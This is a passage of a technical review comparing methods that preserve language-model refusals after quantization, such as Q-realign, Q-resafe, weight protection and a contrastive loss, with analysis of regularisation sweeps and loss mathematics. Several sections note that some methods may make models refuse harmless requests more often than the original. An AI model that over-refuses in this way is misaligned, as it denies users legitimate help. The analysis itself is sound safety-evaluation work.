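| LLaMA-2-7B | 20% | 50.96% | 10.97% | 47.87% | 47.29% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 67.11% | 4.02% | 68.78% | 66.47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 60.38% | 5.78% | 74.29% | 72.79% |

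The paper is inconsistent about whether the "before" models were at 16 bits or already quantized. This matters little, because ordinary 8-bit rounding would be very unlikely to lower the rate of harmful replies by 30 points.

A much simpler defence, PTST, achieved a good part of the gain. It fine-tunes the model without a safety instruction, then adds one to the prompt when the model runs. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, PTST lowered harmful replies to 11.53% without extra training. Q-realign's lead over PTST was larger with 20% harmful data, when 10.97% of its replies were harmful, compared with 19.61% for PTST.

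The results are less convincing at lower precision. With 10% harmful data, a W4A16 build gave harmful replies 13.63% of the time, compared with 8.65% at W8A8, and had an accuracy of 45.36%. At W4A4, only 2.88% of replies were harmful, but accuracy had fallen to 28.36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues call that low harmful score meaningless.

### Projecting an update onto safe directions

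*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes a repair for quantized models fine-tuned with LoRA. The method projects the trained update onto a subspace associated with safe behaviour, keeping the part that lies in the subspace and discarding the rest. For example, if the update is (3, 4) and the only safe direction is (1, 0), the result is (3, 0). The projection needs no further training, but the discarded part may include some of what the model learned about its task. Le also studies hybrid precision as a way to preserve neurons that matter for safety.

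SafeLoRA, a related method for unquantized models, gives some idea of what to expect. It also projects LoRA updates onto a safety-aligned subspace. Tan and colleagues used it as a comparison method, and with 5% harmful data it reduced harmful replies only from 40.38% to 36.73%.

### The objection about data and precision

One objection to repairing a model after quantization damages it is that the repair needs extra data and leaves some weights at higher precision, while a safety term in the quantization objective needs neither safety data nor mixed precision. The three tested methods differ considerably in their requirements. The build sizes below for critical weight protection and Q-realign are calculated for 7 billion weights.

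| Method | Data | What it changes | Reported computing cost | Size of the build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical weight protection | 128 examples from each of four datasets | Which weights stay at 16 bits | Not reported; needs gradients for the full model | 9.8 GB |
| Q-resafe, 4 bits | Unlabelled prompts, with replies from the original and the build | The weights, through a quantized update | 1.2 GPU-hours | 3.5 GB |
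| Q-realign, W8A8 | 1,000 prompts for the probes, 200 for quantization | Scales, shifts and clipping limits | 1.4 GPU-hours and 7.0 GB of GPU memory | 7 GB |

The point about mixed precision applies to critical weight protection and to Q-resafe's version for AWQ, but not to Q-resafe's main version or Q-realign, which keep the same bit width throughout. Q-resafe and Q-realign do need data, but only a little. Neither needs people to write safe replies, and Q-realign's probes work for any model fine-tuned from the same chat model. Tan and colleagues repaired a 7-billion-weight model in about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

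The objection also leaves out that the harmful prompts in safety data identify which behaviour to protect. With the contrastive loss, that behaviour has to be inferred from Wikipedia. A method that keeps a build close to its chat model will also preserve that model's flaws, so if fine-tuning has already removed the refusals, an accurate copy won't have them either.

The need for access to the undamaged model is a more practical obstacle. Q-realign uses that model to fit the probes, and Q-resafe uses it to write the preferred replies. *Q-resafe* suggests that another well-aligned model could write them, but reports no test of this. Someone who has downloaded only a quantized file may have neither the original model nor the hardware to run it.

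None of the three papers tests over-refusal on harmless requests that sound dangerous. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and MMLU would reveal a build that refused everything, but they contain few prompts of that kind. This gap matters most for Q-realign, because its probes are trained to separate Alpaca's everyday instructions from BeaverTails' harmful ones, and a question about killing a Python process may look more like the harmful ones.

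## Whether safety gains level off as regularisation grows

The contrastive loss, Q-realign and critical weight protection each have a setting that controls how strongly they favour safety. Strengthening a moderate setting that already helps might help more, make no difference or do harm. Saturation is the point beyond which more regularisation brings no measurable safety gain.

As regularisation strength grows, the safety score can stop rising in several ways. On a plateau, the score stays about the same, though perplexity may keep rising, so the lowest strength on the plateau is the sensible choice. After a peak, the score declines while the build still produces normal text, so overshooting reduces safety as well as fluency. In a collapse, the build stops working as a language model, and its safety score may fall or, if gibberish counts as harmless, appear to improve. Telling these cases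 apart requires testing several strengths, measuring quality as well as safety, and repeating the build at each strength.

### Five strengths of the contrastive penalty

Wee and colleagues tested three versions of the loss on LLaMA-3.1-8B at W4A4, varying α, the weight of the term that pushes the quantized model away from its base model. CAQ's own filtered loss pulls the quantized model towards the chat model on the chat model's most likely tokens, and pushes it away from the base model on the tokens where the chat and base models differ most. The full-vocabulary loss applies both terms to every token. The likeliest-token loss applies the pull to the chat model's most likely tokens and the push to the base model's most likely tokens.

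Each cell gives perplexity, then SafetyBench accuracy. The α = 0 row comes from the comparison of objectives described earlier, because the losses have no push term at that setting.

| α | Filtered loss | Full-vocabulary loss | Likeliest-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.29, 57.5% | 8.28, 58.0% | 8.29, 57.5% |
| 0.10 | 8.28, 58.6% | 8.35, 58.4% | 8.34, 58.6% |
| 0.20 | 8.31, 58.7% | 8.42, 58.5% | 8.45, 58.5% |
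| 0.50 | 8.40, 58.1% | 8.86, 59.1% | 8.95, 58.7% |
| 0.75 | 8.41, 60.1% | 10.68, 59.7% | 10.79, 60.5% |
| 1.00 | 8.43, 59.0% | 69,031, 55.7% | 210,176, 55.2% |

With the filtered loss, the model doesn't collapse at any of these strengths. Its perplexity rises by less than 2% from the lowest α to the highest, while its SafetyBench score dips at 0.50, peaks at 0.75 and falls by 1.1 points at 1.00. Weak regularisation achieves a good part of the gain. At α = 0.10, the model scores 1.1 points higher than with no regularisation, with no increase in perplexity, compared with a gain of 2.6 points at 0.75.

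With the full-vocabulary loss, safety knowledge rises more smoothly, increasing at every step up to α = 0.75, but perplexity also rises, eventually very steeply. The most-likely-token loss produces the best SafetyBench score in the table, 60.5%, but that build's perplexity is 28% higher than the filtered build's at the same α.

The two collapsed builds show why a sweep needs a quality measure. A model that gave equal probability to all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The likeliest-token build's perplexity was even higher, so it must have given many correct tokens almost no probability. Yet it scored 55.2% on SafetyBench, slightly more than QuaRot's working build (54.8%). A multiple-choice test can miss this kind of damage if the scoring only compares the answer options with one another. Judged by SafetyBench alone, the builds at α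 = 1.00 would seem a little less safe than the others, even though they could hardly write a sentence.

### More tokens in the push term

Wee and colleagues do use the word "saturate", but about k, the number of tokens that the push term covers, and not about α. They varied k on the same model, evidently with α at 0.75:

| k | SafetyBench | Change from k = 0 (points) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
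| 0 | 57.5% | none | 8.29 |
| 5 | 57.0% | −0.5 | 8.31 |
| 10 | 58.4% | +0.9 | 8.34 |
| 50 | 57.4% | −0.1 | 8.36 |
| 100 | 59.1% | +1.6 | 8.39 |
| 500 | 60.1% | +2.6 | 8.41 |
| 1,000 | 59.7% | +2.2 | 8.43 |

They write that safety improves consistently up to 500 tokens and that the gains then saturate. The score generally rises over that range, but it falls at 5 tokens and again at 50. The claim of saturation rests on the single setting above 500, which scored 0.4 points lower, a difference of about 46 questions.

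The full-vocabulary loss roughly shows what happens with far more than 1,000 tokens. At α = 0.75 it also scores 59.7%, but its perplexity is 10.68 instead of 8.43. The comparison isn't exact, because that loss extends the pull term to the whole vocabulary as well. Still, it suggests that beyond a few hundred tokens, wider coverage reduces fluency without adding safety knowledge, which is the best support in these results for a plateau.

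### A peak or a plateau?

If Wee and colleagues used all of SafetyBench's questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.5 points, as noted earlier. They don't state how many they used, and fewer would mean a larger error. Treating two builds as separate samples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so the drop from 60.1% to 59.0% is borderline. (The builds answer the same questions, which should make the true figure somewhat smaller.)

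This leaves out the variation between builds made with the same settings, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The sweep over k allows a crude estimate. If the true curve is smooth, each score should be close to the average of its two neighbours. The five scores with two neighbours typically differ from that average by about 1 point. Each difference combines the noise of three scores, so dividing by √1.5 gives the noise in one of them, about 0.8 points. The estimate is rough because the settings are unevenly spaced and the true curve may bend.

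With that much noise, the filtered loss's sweep alone can't distinguish a peak at α = 0.75 from a plateau that begins at 0.10. The five scores from α = 0.10 to 1.00 average 58.9% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, about what noise alone would produce if α made no difference in that range. In that case, the best of five scores would be about 59.8% on average, and the actual best is 60.1%.

The other two losses also score highest at 0.75, which suggests that the gain there is real. Averaged over the three losses, the scores are 58.5%, 58.6% and 58.6% at the three lower strengths and 60.1% at 0.75. The 1.5-point gap would be a little over two standard errors if the builds were independent, but they may share a random seed and a calibration sample, which could make their errors similar. The other two losses also can't show whether a milder decline begins at 1.00, because their builds have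 collapsed by that strength.

Repeating the sweep with ten builds at each of six strengths would narrow the 90% interval for a difference to about ±0.6 points. Wee and colleagues report that quantizing LLaMA-2-7B takes 26 minutes, so the 60 builds would take only 26 hours on one A100, plus the time for testing. The sweep should also include strengths above 1, where the filtered loss might still fail, and more than one model. Most importantly, it should measure refusals of both jailbreaks and harmless requests, not only safety knowledge.

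### Where the contrastive loss leads

The collapse at α = 1.00 follows from the form of the full-vocabulary loss. With q for the build's probabilities, that loss is

L(q) = KL(p_chat ‖ q) − α · KL(p_base ‖ q) = −Σ w · log q + constant

where w = p_chat − α · p_base for each token. The values of w add up to 1 − α. If α is below 1 and no w is negative, dividing them by 1 − α gives a probability distribution. The loss is then a multiple of the cross-entropy between that distribution and q, which is lowest when the two are equal:

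q* = (p_chat − α · p_base) / (1 − α)

If any token has a negative w, the loss has no lower bound, because it keeps falling as the build gives that token less and less probability.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens to which the chat model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the base model 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The best build at each strength is:

| α | First token | Second token | Third token |
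|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as the chat model) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.744 | 0.189 | 0.067 |
| 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Above 0.25 | no minimum | no minimum | no minimum |

The limit on α is the smallest ratio of the chat model's probability to the base model's for any token, here 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. In a real vocabulary, the limit is probably far lower. A single token with a probability of 0.001 in the base model and 0.00001 in the chat model would reduce it to 0.01, a tenth of the smallest value that Wee and colleagues tried.

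When α is below the limit, the best quantized model exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed, and a larger α exaggerates it further. If fine-tuning made refusals more likely, this model refuses more often than the original, possibly even when requests are harmless. Increasing α therefore doesn't necessarily reproduce the original's safety behaviour more faithfully.

In an appendix, Wee and colleagues claim that at α = 1 the loss is lowest when the build matches the chat model. The three-token example contradicts this. A build that matches the chat model has a loss of −0.42, but one with probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01 has a loss of −1.28. Changing the first probability to 0.899 and the third to 0.001 lowers the loss to −1.97. The error is in the last step of the proof. KL divergence can't be negative, so the loss is at least −KL(p_base ‖ q). The proof then replaces q with p_chat, which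 turns a bound that varies with the build into a fixed one.

Writing the loss in terms of the logits shows why α = 1 is such a bad setting. The log-probability of a token is its logit z minus log Z, where Z is the sum of e^z over the vocabulary. Substituting this gives

L = −Σ w · z + (1 − α) · log Z + constant

The log Z term grows when any logit becomes very large, so it limits how far the optimiser pushes the logits. Its weight is 0.90 at α = 0.10, 0.50 at α = 0.50, 0.25 at α = 0.75 and zero at α = 1. Without it, the loss is linear in the logits, and each update pushes them in the same direction as the last, however far they have already moved. Perplexity under the full-vocabulary loss rises as this weight falls, slowly at first, then by a fifth between α = 0.50 and α = 0.75, and then uncontrollably.

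### What filtering and the transformations change

Filtering doesn't give the loss a minimum. With k = 2 in the three-token example, the top set contains the first and second tokens, and the difference set contains the first and third. The pull term no longer covers the third token, so nothing opposes the push on it. If the first two tokens keep their ratio of 7 to 2, the pull term stays at zero. As the third token's probability then falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the filtered loss at α = 0.10 falls from −0.06 to −0.18 to −0.31, and it keeps falling. The full-vocabulary loss does have a minimum at that strength, so filtering makes the problem worse in this example.

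Wee and colleagues attribute the stability of their filtered loss to reduced noise. Most tokens in the vocabulary are unlikely, and the two models assign them nearly the same probability, so leaving them out should make the updates more reliable. But the likeliest-token loss also leaves them out, and it had the worst collapse. The choice of tokens in the push term evidently matters, but the paper doesn't establish why.

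The learned transformations limit what the loss can do, because they act only through rounding errors and use the same rotations and scales for every text. This helps explain why all three losses give working builds at low α, although the losses probably have no minimum there. The limit doesn't rule out a collapse, because badly chosen scales can make rounding errors very large. The two losses that failed used the same kind of transformations as the filtered loss.

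Because the loss has no minimum, the result also depends on when training stops. More training steps or a higher learning rate could have much the same effect as a higher α. Wee and colleagues give these settings only in their supplementary scripts and report no sweep over them. So even if safety gains do level off at α = 0.75, that might hold only for the length of training they used.

### A penalty that fades

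Q-realign's safety penalty weakens as it succeeds. For a harmful prompt that the probe scores at s, where a positive score means "harmful", the penalty is λ · log(1 + e^−s). Its derivative shows how hard it pushes the score upwards:

push = λ / (1 + e^s)

The push is 0.73λ at a score of −1, 0.50λ at the boundary, 0.05λ at 3 and 0.002λ at 6. A prompt already well on the harmful side therefore has little further influence, whereas the contrastive loss keeps pushing down a token with a negative w no matter how unlikely the token has become.

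λ therefore has diminishing returns. If the scores rise until the push equals a fixed resistance from the rest of the objective, then once they are well above zero, doubling λ raises them by only about 0.7, the natural logarithm of 2. In practice the resistance won't be constant, but the gain from each doubling should still be modest.

Tan and colleagues don't report a sweep over λ, but they vary the share of harmful prompts in the calibration data. This has an effect similar to changing λ, because harmful prompts contribute only to the safety penalty and ordinary prompts only to the reconstruction error. Raising that share from half to three-quarters triples the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

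When half the prompts were harmful, the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B model gave harmful replies 15.77% of the time and had an accuracy of 47.69%. At the default share of three-quarters, it gave harmful replies 8.65% of the time and had an accuracy of 47.77%. Safety improved without reducing accuracy and showed no sign of levelling off up to that share. Tan and colleagues report that accuracy did level off, with little further gain from reducing the share below 75%.

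When all the prompts were harmful, harmful replies became very rare, but only because of the incoherence described earlier. A fading push didn't prevent this, since even a weak push can move the activations a long way when nothing opposes it. Any plateau would have to lie between 75% and 100%, where Tan and colleagues report no results.

### Protecting more of the weights

The strength of critical weight protection is the share of weights kept at 16 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues tried 20%, 40% and 60% on Llama-3.1-8B, each with three values of β, the setting that penalises weights important for general ability. For the protected builds below, the Do-Not-Answer and SafetyBench figures are averaged over the three β values, and the HEx-PHI figures are for β = 1. The bits per weight are calculated.

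| Share at 16 bits | Bits per weight | Attack success, Do-Not-Answer | Attack success, HEx-PHI | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (AWQ) | 4.0 | 6.0% | 9.0% | 75.9% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 4.9% | 6.7% | 73.9% |
| 40% | 8.8 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 76.0% |
| 60% | 11.2 | 4.9% | 7.3% | 75.8% |
| 100% (original) | 16.0 | 6.1% | 9.7% | 76.5% |

Attack success is about the same whether the method protects 20% of the weights or 60%. On HEx-PHI, the three protected builds gave 20, 21 and 22 harmful replies to 300 requests. Any safety gain has therefore levelled off by 20%. Protecting 20% of the weights instead of 60% would reduce a build with 7 billion weights from 9.8 GB to 5.6 GB, making it smaller than an 8-bit build.

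Comparing the endpoints casts doubt on the gain itself. Protecting every weight restores the original model, whose attack success is almost the same as plain AWQ's on both tests. The protected builds score lower than both, so their attack success must rise again as the protected share approaches 100%. A method that only preserved the original's refusals should score between AWQ and the original, apart from noise. Either mixing exact and rounded weights makes this model refuse more than it originally did, or the difference comes from chance or the software. The gap between AWQ and the average 20% build on Do-Not-Answer is only about ten of the 939 instructions.

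SafetyBench moves in an odd way too. Protecting 20% of the weights lowers the score by 2 points compared with protecting none, and all three builds at that share show the drop. That is too large to blame on the choice of questions. Keeping more weights exact should not damage a model's knowledge, so some interaction with AWQ's scaling may be responsible. (The original scores 76.5% here and 62.6% in the tests by Wee and colleagues, so the SafetyBench figures of the two sweeps aren't comparable.)

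Changing β from 0.5 to 1.5 has no consistent effect either. Attack success on Do-Not-Answer ranges from 4.3% to 5.6% over the nine builds. The setting used in the main experiments, 60% with β = 1, has the lowest rate, while the other eight average 5.1%. As with α = 0.75 in the contrastive loss, the main result is the best in its sweep, so it probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat.

Al Hakim and colleagues also varied the share using Q-resafe's method of scoring weights. As the share fell from 60% to 20%, attack success was 3.8%, 4.0% and 3.4% on Do-Not-Answer, and 8.3%, 8.0% and 9.3% on HEx-PHI. The 20% share thus gave the best result on Do-Not-Answer and the worst on HEx-PHI. Testing a build that keeps a random 20% of the weights at 16 bits would help to interpret all these figures. If it did equally well, the flat curve would mean that the choice of weights hardly matters, rather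 than that the most critical weights all lie in the top fifth.

### Penalising drift from the original weights

The clearest peak comes from a penalty that wasn't designed for safety. Zhao and colleagues call their full method Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration (SARQC). It extends the drift penalty described at the start of the report to

‖WX − ŴX‖² + λ‖(Ŵ − W)S‖²

where S is a diagonal matrix that penalises drift more heavily in important channels. One version of the method uses this objective to choose AWQ's scales. Another builds it into GPTQ by replacing the matrix XXᵀ with XXᵀ + λSSᵀ.

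In the GPTQ version, λ = 0 gives ordinary GPTQ. As λ grows, the diagonal term outweighs the correlations between inputs that GPTQ relies on, and the method approaches plain rounding. The grid has a finite number of values, so the rounded weights stop changing beyond some λ. The effect of the drift penalty therefore levels off, but not necessarily at the best score. LLaMA-2-7B reached its best average accuracy at a moderate λ, between the two extremes.

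Zhao and colleagues explain the peak with a bound on how far the reconstruction error on new inputs can differ from the error on the calibration text. For all quantized weights within a distance R of the originals, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

R² · M² · √( log(2N/δ) / (2n) )

where M is the largest possible size of an input, N is the number of possible quantized versions within that distance and n is the number of calibration inputs. Halving R cuts the bound to a quarter or less, so a small drift makes the calibration error a better guide to the error elsewhere. But restricting the drift also rules out some of the choices that fit the calibration text best. A moderate λ balances the two. The bound also shrinks as n grows, which agrees with the finding that SARQC's advantage over GPTQ was larger with fewer calibration samples.

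The accuracy gains at 4 bits are modest. On LLaMA-2-7B, average accuracy over the eight tasks was 55.8% with GPTQ, 56.5% when the penalty omitted S, and 57.1% with the full penalty, which matched the original model. About a quarter of the gain from GPTQ to the full penalty comes from four more correct answers on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. On Qwen3-MoE-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, the full-penalty version scored a point higher than the original, which also suggests that these averages are noisy.

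The eight tasks cover common sense, knowledge, reading and programming, and the only other quality measure is perplexity. None of these tests safety, so the peak is evidence about general ability and not about refusals.

The theorem doesn't establish that a drift penalty protects refusals, because it assumes that the calibration inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use, and Zhao and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia text. The penalty could still plausibly protect refusals, because it limits the error on inputs missing from the calibration text, and harmful requests are usually missing.

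The main builds in Kaya's audit used plain 4-bit rounding, which is roughly what the GPTQ version of SARQC approaches at high λ. This rounding keeps every weight close to its original value, but refusals still shifted clearly in two of the three models, in opposite directions. The λ that is best for accuracy may therefore not be the best for safety. Running harmful and harmless prompts through builds made at several values of λ would test this.
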